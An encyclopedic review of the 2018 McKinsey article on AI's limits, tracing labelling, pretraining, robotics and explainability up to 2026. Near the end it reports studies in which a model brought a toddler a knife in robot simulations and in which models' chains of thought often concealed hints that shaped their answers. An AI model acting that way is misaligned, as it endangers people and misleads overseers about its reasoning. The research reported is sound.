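# "What AI Can and Can't Do (Yet) for Your Business" (2018), by Michael Chui, James Manyika and Mehdi Miremadi

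## The article, its authors and the machine learning of 2018

*What AI can and can't do (yet) for your business* is an article on the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) by Michael Chui, James Manyika and Mehdi Miremadi, three partners at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. It appeared in January 2018 in the firm's journal, McKinsey Quarterly. The eleven-page article is for executives rather than engineers. It covers machine learning, the practice of building a system by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules, and especially deep learning, the branch behind most of the AI successes of the 2010s. The partners described five limitations of the technology and some techniques that might overcome them, and closed with four pieces of advice for firms.

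They cited "hundreds of real-world use cases" and conversations with researchers as evidence. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Jack Clark of OpenAI, Jeffrey Dean of Google Brain, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, among others. The article does not list the use cases or count how often each limitation occurred in them, so it is best read as informed judgement. Several of the promising techniques it describes came from the laboratories of the people the partners thanked.

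In 2018 Chui was a partner of the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, and Manyika was its chairman. Miremadi was a partner in McKinsey's Chicago office. Chui, who holds a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science, is now a senior fellow at QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business. His profile page, McKinsey's *Michael Chui*, lists several years of publications on automation before 2018, including the 2017 reports *Harnessing automation for a future that works* and *Jobs lost, jobs gained*. A 2016 article, "Where machines could replace humans—and where they can't (yet)", has the same parenthesis in its title. Manyika left for Google, where he is now senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society. McKinsey's *James Manyika* lists him as a senior partner emeritus as of January 2022, and Nuwer (2026), in *James Manyika*, interviewed him in his Google role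 for Scientific American.

### How a machine learns from examples

Suppose a factory wants a computer to sort photographs of machine parts into sound and faulty. Rules written by a programmer, such as counting any dark line above a certain length as a crack, fail when the lighting changes or a smear of oil looks like a crack. With machine learning, an inspector instead marks each of several thousand photographs "sound" or "faulty". Each mark is a label, the correct answer attached to a training example, and fitting a system to labelled examples is called supervised learning.

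In deep learning the system is a neural network, a large mathematical function made up of simple units in layers. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. The first layer holds the brightness of every pixel as a number. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The last layer produces a single number, such as 0.3, which means a 30 percent chance that the part is faulty.

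The weights start at random, so the network's first answers are worthless. Training corrects the weights. If the network gives 0.3 for a part that the inspector labelled faulty, where the right answer is 1, an algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to compute how much each weight contributed to the error. Every weight w then changes to w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η a small step size, which moves the weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer better. The process repeats many times over all the photographs, and training succeeds if the network can then sort photographs that were not among them. The image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and learned from roughly a million labelled pictures, as the psychologist Gary Marcus recounts in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018).

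A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is also a neural network, but it learns to predict text. During pretraining, the general first stage, it learns to predict the next word in a passage. The passage contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and engineers can use enormous amounts of text. They then train the model further to follow instructions, partly with examples and ratings from people. Many such models now accept images too, so the factory could show one a photograph and ask in plain words whether the part looks faulty, even though nobody had trained the model for that job. No company sold anything of this kind in January 2018.

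### A moving target and five limitations

Chui and colleagues called AI a "moving target" because its leading edge keeps advancing while a firm tries to reach it. In their experience, executives often knew about their own company's projects but little about what the front-runners were doing. Such a company could fall behind without noticing. It could also run into a barrier it had not foreseen, become less willing to invest, and wait while competitors kept investing.

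The partners used a chart from a McKinsey Global Institute survey of thirteen sectors to show that the gap between leaders and laggards was growing. It plots the share of companies that already used AI at scale or in a core part of the business against the change in AI spending that companies expected over the next three years. Leading sectors also planned to invest more. The adoption axis ends at 32 percent, so even in those sectors most companies had not reached that level of use. Because the spending figures are expectations, the chart doesn't show whether the gap later widened or whether the spending paid off.

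Executives therefore needed to know where AI could not yet help, and to tell technical constraints from organizational ones such as company culture or a shortage of skilled staff. The five limitations are mainly of the technical kind, and most of them are easy to see in the factory example:

1. Data labelling: people must attach the right answer to the examples, as the inspector does, and the work is long and prone to error.
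2. Obtaining massive training data sets: a network may need thousands or even millions of examples, and a factory that seldom makes a bad part has few photographs of faults.
3. Explainability: the finished network consists of millions of weights, from which the factory cannot easily tell a supplier why it rejected a part.
4. Generalizability of learning: a network that sorts gear wheels needs new training before it can sort valves.
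5. Bias: human choices about which data to use, and uneven collection of data across groups of people, can distort decisions such as whom a company recruits.

Chui and colleagues thought that technical work already under way could overcome the problems of labelling, data volume, explanation and generalization, though perhaps only after years. They called bias "a different kind of challenge". Recognizing it takes an understanding of social forces, including how the data came about, as well as a command of data science. But explanation isn't a purely technical problem either. The demand for it comes partly from regulators, as they acknowledged, and no technique can settle what explanation a bank owes to a borrower it has turned down.

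Manyika grouped the limitations differently when he and Chui discussed the same subjects in *The real-world potential and limitations of artificial intelligence*, a McKinsey Quarterly podcast from spring 2018. He saw some as purely technical, such as whether anyone can explain what an algorithm is doing, and others as practical, such as whether the data exist and are labeled. He also spoke of "limitations in use", meaning questions about how transparent an algorithm is and whether the data or the way people collected them is biased.

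This sorting is probably the more useful one for a manager. A firm can often remove a practical limit by spending time and money on more inspectors or photographs, but no single firm can count on funding the discovery of a method that researchers have yet to find. Limits in use depend on what a firm does with its system, so the same opaque network may be harmless in a parts warehouse but unacceptable in a court. Manyika's scheme has no obvious place for generalization, but later in the conversation he called transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on one task for another, "one of the harder problems to solve". He also warned that an executive who relied on a two-year-old conversation with an AI scientist might already be behind.

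### Ng's rule of thumb and Marcus's ten problems

Executives already had a shorter guide with a similar title, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), published in Harvard Business Review. Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain team and then led AI at the Chinese internet company Baidu, attributed almost all recent progress to one type of system, which takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. In the factory, A is the photograph and B is the word "faulty". His rule of thumb for managers was that AI could probably take over, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second of thought. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

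Ng singled out the need for large amounts of data as the main weakness. A program that tags photographs can need hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recognition system needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. He concluded that data protected a business better than software did, because leading teams could copy each other's software within a year or two but would find it very hard to get each other's data.

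Marcus, writing in the same month, was far more sceptical than the McKinsey partners. His list of ten problems with deep learning also begins with its need for large amounts of data. Two more of his problems, limited transfer and a lack of transparency, match limitations in the McKinsey article. He also worries that deep learning presumes a stable world, and Chui and colleagues similarly remark that statistical predictions assume a future like the past. Bias has its own heading in the McKinsey article, but Marcus mentions it in only one sentence, as a possible consequence of opacity.

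Seven of his ten problems have no heading in the McKinsey list. He wrote that deep learning presumed a stable world and had trouble with the nested structure of sentences, with drawing conclusions that a text does not spell out, with using existing knowledge, and with telling causes from correlations. He also wrote that its answers could not be fully trusted and that engineers found it hard to build robust products with it.

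Marcus traced many of these troubles to one weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997 with a small experiment. He trained simple networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could return those numbers and some other even numbers, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network might answer 14. All even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never seen an example that ended in 1. They could fill in gaps between their examples (interpolation) but could not go beyond them (extrapolation), and Marcus held that the much larger networks of 2018 had the same defect.

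This affects how far a business can rely on a model. Marcus cited a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to passages that language systems had to answer questions about. The average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. Chui, Manyika and Miremadi warned that a model may be hard to explain or may treat people unfairly, but only hinted that a model with good test scores can fail on slightly unusual inputs. By the standards of 2018, this is the most serious gap on the list, because the evidence had already been published.

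Marcus also attacked Ng's one-second rule. People need less than a second to understand a sentence, and nobody mistakes a turtle for a rifle, as one image-recognition system had done with a 3D-printed turtle. He feared that such promises would lead to disappointment and a collapse in funding. Chui and colleagues took a position between the two. They took the limits more seriously than Ng did, but expected newer forms of machine learning to gradually reduce most of them. Marcus thought deep learning needed to be supplemented, above all with symbolic AI, in which programs work with explicit rules and variables as algebra does. They disagreed partly because Ng and the McKinsey partners wanted to tell managers what to do in the next few years, while Marcus wanted to know whether deep learning alone could lead to machines as flexible as people.

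### The missing transformer

Chui and colleagues named convolutional and recurrent networks as the two most common kinds of neural network. A convolutional network passes the same small pattern detectors over a whole image, so it can detect a crack anywhere in it. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. They did not mention the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues had introduced seven months earlier in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Developers later built large language models on this design.

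The transformer uses an operation called attention to relate all the words of a passage directly to each other. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word in the passage, and a close match means the other word matters for this one. In the sentence "the part failed because it was cracked", the query for "it" should match the key for "part". The network turns the matches into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words and d is the length of a key.

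Transformers were faster to train than recurrent networks, which process a passage one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips. Vaswani and colleagues trained their large model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than two points on BLEU, the usual score for machine translation.

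It would be unfair to blame the McKinsey partners for passing over the transformer. The 2017 paper dealt with translation and, briefly, with parsing sentences, and its main English-German model still learned from about 4.5 million sentences paired with their correct translations. Marcus did not mention the transformer either. Several of its inventors worked at Google Brain, the laboratory of Jeffrey Dean, whom the partners thanked for his insights, so even good contacts did not guarantee that they would notice it. In hindsight the omission is large. GPT, an early language model based on the transformer, appeared later in 2018, and by the time of the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) the transformer had become the dominant approach to language processing.

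Learning by prediction, the other main ingredient of language models, was also already known. Marcus described a proposal to train networks on video by having them predict the next frame, without human labels. He considered it useful but did not see it as progress towards open-ended inference. He gave the question of whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt as an example of what deep learning could not handle, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had even tried to use it on such problems. Language models trained to predict text now answer that question easily.

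## The need for labelled data, large data sets and a new model for each task

The McKinsey article has separate headings for labelling, data volume and generalization, but a firm in 2018 usually faced all three problems together. Each new use of deep learning needed its own large set of examples, and people had to label most of them. Pretraining on text later changed all three conditions.

Chui and colleagues illustrated the labelling problem with companies that were hiring hundreds of people to annotate hours of video from prototype self-driving cars. In the McKinsey Quarterly podcast, Chui spoke of "an army of people" tracing other cars and lane markings, and found it funny that a technology for automating work was creating so much manual labour.

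The article's example of scarce data was medicine, where limited clinical-trial data make it hard to predict treatment outcomes. Even a small variation in a task could require another large data set. For example, a self-driving vehicle at a mining site with changing weather needs examples of all the conditions it might encounter. According to the article, whatever a model had achieved in one use case applied only to that use case, so companies had to pay for new models repeatedly, even for very similar jobs.

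In April 2018, the three partners and several colleagues gave figures for these data needs in *Notes from the AI frontier*, a McKinsey Global Institute study of more than 400 use cases. By one estimate it cites, a supervised system needed around 5,000 labelled examples per category to perform acceptably, and a data set of at least 10 million to match or exceed people. Because data also went out of date, firms had to refresh the model at least monthly in a third of the cases and daily in almost a quarter, especially in marketing, supply chains and manufacturing.

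These thresholds were rough even then. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Nature, 2017), Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues took a network trained on 1.28 million everyday pictures and trained it further on about 129,000 images of skin disease. It matched 21 dermatologists with far fewer than 10 million labels. Engineers commonly reused image networks in this way by 2018, so the claim that a model's learning stayed within one use case was too strong, though it was much closer to the truth for language and business records.

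### The labels one factory needs

Suppose a factory wants to sort photographs of machine parts into 20 types of defect. At 5,000 labelled photographs per type, it needs 100,000. An inspector who spends ten seconds on each will need about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. If a second factory has different cameras and lighting, the firm may have to repeat much of the job. The factory also needs enough photographs of each defect to label. If a certain crack occurs in one part out of 10,000, the factory has to make 50 million parts to collect 5,000 photographs of it.

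With a current model that accepts images, an engineer can describe the defects in words and put perhaps five photographs of each type in the prompt, 100 in all. But the firm still needs other labelled photographs to measure how often the model is wrong. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² photographs, or 456 for an error rate near 5 percent and a margin of two percentage points. Testing all 20 defects separately takes about 9,100 labels and 25 hours, roughly a tenth of the original work.

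Rare defects are still a problem. If the factory has only 20 photographs of a crack and the model gets every one right, its true error rate for that crack could still be as high as 14 percent at the same level of confidence.

Test material is scarce for most other work too. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public AI benchmarks with the tasks that make up American jobs. Only 208 of 923 occupations have any task with five or more test questions. Mercor sells data for training and testing models, so it gains from drawing attention to this gap, but a firm that wants to test AI on work in one of the other 715 occupations would probably have to write its own test.

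### How text supplies its own labels

In pretraining, the next word of a passage serves as the label. Take the sentence "The bearing failed because it ran without oil". The network receives "The" and has to predict "bearing", then receives "The bearing" and has to predict "failed", and so on to the end. At each step it assigns a probability to every word it knows. (In practice it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. If the network gave "oil" a probability of 2 percent, the error is 3.9; at 60 percent it would be 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these errors over the whole collection of text:

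E = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A page of 500 words thus yields about 500 exercises with correct answers.

One model can do many tasks because its training text contains many tasks. To predict the next word well, the network has to learn grammar, but it also helps to know which French sentence follows an English one on a bilingual page, or which diagnosis follows a list of symptoms. A user can turn a task into a prediction by writing the beginning of a suitable text. If the prompt contains three inspection notes, each followed by the name of a defect, and then a fourth note, the most likely continuation is the name of the fourth defect. This method, called few-shot learning, does not change the model's weights, and the same model can then be used to translate a contract.

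OpenAI's GPT-3 made the method famous in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues described the model, which had 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It answered 64 percent of questions on a general knowledge quiz correctly with no examples in the prompt, and 71 percent with several dozen. It scored about 72 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, with 32 examples per task. That was slightly above an older model trained on thousands of labelled examples, but well below the best specialized system, which scored 89. It got about 80 percent of three-digit additions right but only a quarter of four-digit ones, which resembles the trouble with unfamiliar inputs that Marcus had described in 2018.

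Pretraining removes the need for labels where the relevant knowledge is already in text or pictures that a developer can collect. It can't supply the results of a clinical trial that nobody has run, or the vibration records of a machine that only one company owns. To forecast from such records, firms still often fit a smaller model to their own data. McKinsey wrote in 2023 that older kinds of machine learning remained highly effective for numerical prediction and optimization.

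### What became of the proposed remedies

Chui and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to reduce the need for labels. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually does more of what earns rewards. They pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and then beat an earlier version that had studied human games. They called the technique "unsupervised", but textbooks treat it as a third branch beside supervised and unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without labels or rewards. The host of the podcast placed reinforcement learning under supervised learning.

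Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models, a use the article did not predict. The article suggested using it for stock portfolios, product recommendations and truck routes. It said the method works so long as the learning environment is representative of the real world, and that condition has held up well. A board game meets it perfectly because the simulation has the same rules as the game, but few business tasks meet it.

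The article's other main remedy for labelling was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The partners hoped that a GAN could generate pictures of tumours, so that a detection system would need fewer images labelled by doctors. GANs produced convincing pictures, but from about 2021 diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, largely replaced them. GANs also cannot reliably generate a rare type of tumour that is missing from their training images, because they learn what tumours look like from those images. Developers still train models on artificial data, and now use language models to write practice problems for other language models.

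To address the shortage of data, the article proposed one-shot learning, in which a model first trains on variants of a task in a simulation and then needs only a few real examples, perhaps one. Prompting with examples later achieved much of this for text and images, though the models relied on general pretraining rather than a simulator built for the task. Prompting with examples has begun to work for robots too. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an experiment by Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model then controlled a robot arm and completed the same task on its first attempt.

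The article's best prediction was transfer learning, which it called promising. It gave the example of an oil company that applies a maintenance model developed for wells to its pipelines. Large language models are transfer learning on a vast scale, because a developer trains one model once and millions of people use it for different jobs. The article, though, described transfer between similar tasks, such as from a customer's taste in music to their taste in books.

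Chui, Manyika and Miremadi also had high hopes for automated model design. They mentioned Google's AutoML, which had designed image networks as good as those designed by human engineers, and thought it might relieve the shortage of skilled staff. Most firms instead avoided the shortage by renting a finished model from a developer. Those models use the transformer architecture, which people designed without AutoML.

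### Who labels what now

Manyika predicted in the podcast that the labelling problem would be around "for quite a while". He was right, although the labels have changed. After pretraining, developers pay people to compare pairs of answers. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the formula 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)) gives the probability that a person would prefer A. If A scores two points higher than B, people should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores.

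Such ratings taught chatbots to sound clever more than to be reliable, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on data workers. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions users might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, compared with ten seconds for the factory's inspector. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for such work.

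Developers also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can practise and a program called a verifier checks whether it has done the job. The article's condition about realistic environments still applies, but such environments can now be bought. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), on the data industry in China, reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a person used an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a full record of a piece of work. These records are a commercial version of the "in-stream supervision" that Chui and colleagues mentioned, in which people label data simply by using a product.

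AI developers spend large sums on training data produced by people. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce such data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that revenue came from developers of AI models, and the company pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which summarises a report by The Information. Mercor would therefore have paid its contractors about $400 million in six months. The six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

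Labels still cost money, but in 2026 the model's developer pays for most of them, whereas the factory in 2018 paid for its own. The developer pays lawyers, doctors and programmers to provide the labels and spreads the cost over all its customers.

The work is still as error-prone as the article said. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Faulty tests are worse than faulty labels in one way, because a developer who trusts them may misjudge whether a model has improved.

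### How much text is left

Pretraining replaced the shortage of labels with a possible shortage of text. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens in 2020. Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from about 36 trillion, 120 times as many. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

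Qwen3's training set equals about an eighth of the stock of text on the central estimate, and more than a third on the lowest. Running out would not stop progress, because developers can reuse good text, generate new text with models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Qwen3's training set already included text written by other models. But the limited supply helps explain why developers now pay so much for the time of experts such as lawyers. The easy gains from collecting more web pages are finite, and expert work of this kind was never on the web.

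### Earlier dates for human-level performance

McKinsey revised its expectations after ChatGPT appeared. In 2017 its researchers had estimated that technology might understand natural language as well as a median person in 2027 at the earliest. In June 2023 McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, co-written by Chui, moved that date to 2023. McKinsey's estimate of the share of working time that existing technology could in theory automate rose from about 50 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. According to McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, the new estimates had technology matching people in some abilities 40 years sooner than the old ones.

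These are expert assessments, not measurements, but the revisions show that automation specialists had been too cautious about language, the area where pretraining helped most. The estimate for applying expertise rose by 34 percentage points, while the estimates for physical work changed much less.

By November 2025, the same line of research covered robots as well as software. In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), again including Chui, estimated that technology already demonstrated could in theory automate activities that take up about 57 percent of US work hours. They stressed that they were not forecasting job losses and that adoption might take decades. The 2023 figure covered the world economy and used a different analysis, so the new estimate is not a downward revision of it.

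### Robots and the coffee test

In the 2018 podcast, Manyika suggested a test for general learning that he credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes the "coffee test" if it can walk into an unfamiliar American household and make a cup of coffee. To do this, it has to find what it needs in a strange kitchen and work equipment it has never seen. Manyika thought such ordinary problems might be a better test of general ability than the narrow technical ones that impress people.

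Robotics lacks a ready supply of training data because the web holds plenty of text but few records of which way to turn a wrist. Usually, a person guides a robot through a task hundreds of times and a model is then trained on the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. This work resembles the video labelling of 2018 but is more tiring. One operator, Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

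Pretraining helps here too. In September 2026 the company Figure sent its humanoid into 30 homes that it had never entered, to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels. After pretraining on a large collection of human behaviour, the robot fully completed 56 percent of its attempts, compared with 9 percent for an otherwise identical model without that pretraining. But 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out that engineers had trained the robot on those three chores elsewhere. It could do a familiar chore in a new home, which a 2018 model would have struggled to do, but the experiment did not test whether it could take on a new chore.

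Another approach is to use one general-purpose language model for many tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had several of these models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep only its notes and code from practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher.

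One of the ten tasks is to pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper. This is a single step of the coffee test, and the kettle is supplied and practice is allowed. HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford that uses the earlier GPT-6 Astra, comes closer to the rest of the test. Without training for the particular kitchen, its humanoid gathered bags of coffee on a counter and fetched medicine from a drawer whose position it had stored. However, it worked slowly and did not search through the kitchen for things, according to 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026). The coffee test requires such a search because it takes place in a stranger's house.

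Success on one task is still a poor guide to success on another. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, although the two tasks are nearly the same to a person.

The gap can be just as wide when only the setting changes. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures don't show how often a robot would fail in a home. Even so, a model that behaves well when a firm tests it in a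 chat window may not behave as well once the firm connects it to a machine.

Anthropic found in 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained. A robot score therefore depends on the whole system, not only the language model.

Manyika said in 2018 that work on general problems was moving "much, much more slowly" than work on narrow ones. That recently stopped being true in robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the three months to November 2026. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for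 robots.

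## Explaining results, and bias in data and algorithms

Explainability and bias matter most when a model's decision affects a person. In the McKinsey Quarterly podcast, Manyika gave the examples of a bank that refuses someone a mortgage and a court that grants bail to one defendant but not another. The people refused may want to know why. Chui said an engineer could answer by reading out the network's million weights, which fully determine the output, but that this would mean nothing to a human being.

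Chui and colleagues believed that the difficulty of explaining AI's results was one reason firms had been slow to adopt it where they needed explanations. They described three techniques that might help: LIME, generalized additive models and attention maps.

### LIME and the tree frog

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, which can explain a single prediction of any model using only the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a machine part and outputs a 90 percent chance that the part is faulty. An engineer divides the photograph into patches, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and records the network's output for each copy. The engineer then fits a simple formula that predicts the output by adding up one number, or weight, for each visible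 patch. The fit gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. If the output drops to 20 percent whenever the patch with a dark line is greyed out, that patch gets a weight of about 0.7, while patches that make no difference get a weight near zero.

In symbols, LIME finds the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's output for an altered copy z, and z′ marks each patch as 1 if visible or 0 if hidden. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, for example by ruling out any that uses more than ten patches.

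The McKinsey article illustrates LIME with a picture of a tree frog from O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. Google's Inception network's top three answers for the whole picture were "tree frog" at 54 percent, billiard balls at 7 percent and a balloon at 5 percent. LIME identifies the patches of the picture behind each answer. According to LIME, the first rested mainly on the frog's face. The frog's eyes and hands look a little like billiard balls on a green table, and a heart in the picture resembles a red balloon. The McKinsey caption wrongly implies that the probabilities were calculated with most of the picture hidden.

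LIME can expose a model that gives right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf but no husky stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three still did after seeing which parts of the images it relied on. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

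However, a LIME explanation only approximates the model's behaviour around one case. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the colour of the whole image, no set of patches can explain that label. LIME also makes its altered copies at random, so a second run may give a somewhat different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this problem. A firm can still use LIME on a language model it rents, but one explanation may take thousands of queries.

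### Additive models and the asthma patients

With a generalized additive model, people can read the model itself. The McKinsey article cites Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, who write it as

g(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve for a single feature, such as income or age, and g is a fixed conversion between the prediction and the sum. Suppose a loan applicant gets +1.2 for income, −0.9 for existing debt and +0.1 for years in the same job. The sum is 0.4, which the usual conversion turns into a 60 percent chance of repayment. Without the deduction for debt it would be 79 percent, so the bank can tell the applicant exactly how much the debt lowered the prediction.

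This clarity reduces accuracy somewhat, because the model cannot capture most combinations of features. Lou and colleagues compared average errors over a range of tasks, setting the error of an older additive method at 1.00. The average error was 1.45 for straight-line models, 0.95 for the best additive models and 0.84 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

A hospital example shows why the loss may be worth accepting. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The most accurate was a neural network. But a simpler system, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Sending them home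 based on this pattern would have endangered them. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned it too, and rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model that also included a few pairs of features to the same data. It learned the same false pattern, but a doctor could see the curve for asthma and redraw it. The model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for the forest.

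Additive models work well on tables of numbers, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes a modern version as comparable to the leading methods for such data. Additive models are little use for photographs or cover letters, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. For lending, using additive models was probably the article's most useful suggestion, and a bank could have followed it in 2018.

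### The dispute over attention maps

A network with attention gives every word a weight. The words with the largest weights are not necessarily the reason for the output, but the McKinsey article treats them that way when it highlights some words in restaurant reviews as relevant to the food and others as relevant to the service.

A year later, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on recurrent networks. They argued that if attention explains an output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. They found only weak agreement, and could often change the weights drastically without affecting the output. In one hostile film review, the network gave the most weight to "waste". When Jain and Wallace substituted weights that favoured "was", the network judged the review just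 as negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so replacing them by hand for one review at a time proves little. They instead trained whole networks to produce misleading attention, and found that it could not differ as much from the original as weights replaced by hand. They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that read each word in isolation. The model scored 0.75 out of 1 at detecting diabetes from hospital notes with the original weights and 0.50 with the misleading ones, but on a similar task about anaemia both sets did equally well. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several.

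The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as an explanation. A borrower needs the stricter kind, because someone who is told that a loan was refused because of debt will try to pay off the debt. Attention maps are even harder to read in large language models, which have many layers with many sets of attention weights in each. Chui, Manyika and Miremadi could not have known of this dispute, but attention maps turned out to be the weakest of their three suggestions.

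### Reasons in words

Asking a language model to explain its decision seems much simpler, though the reasons it gives need not be the ones that drove the decision. A bank can ask a model why it rejected an application and get a fluent answer in seconds, but the model generates that answer by prediction, like any other text. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.

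Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints that influence their answers. Twelve models with downloadable weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints in the prompt, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of such cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

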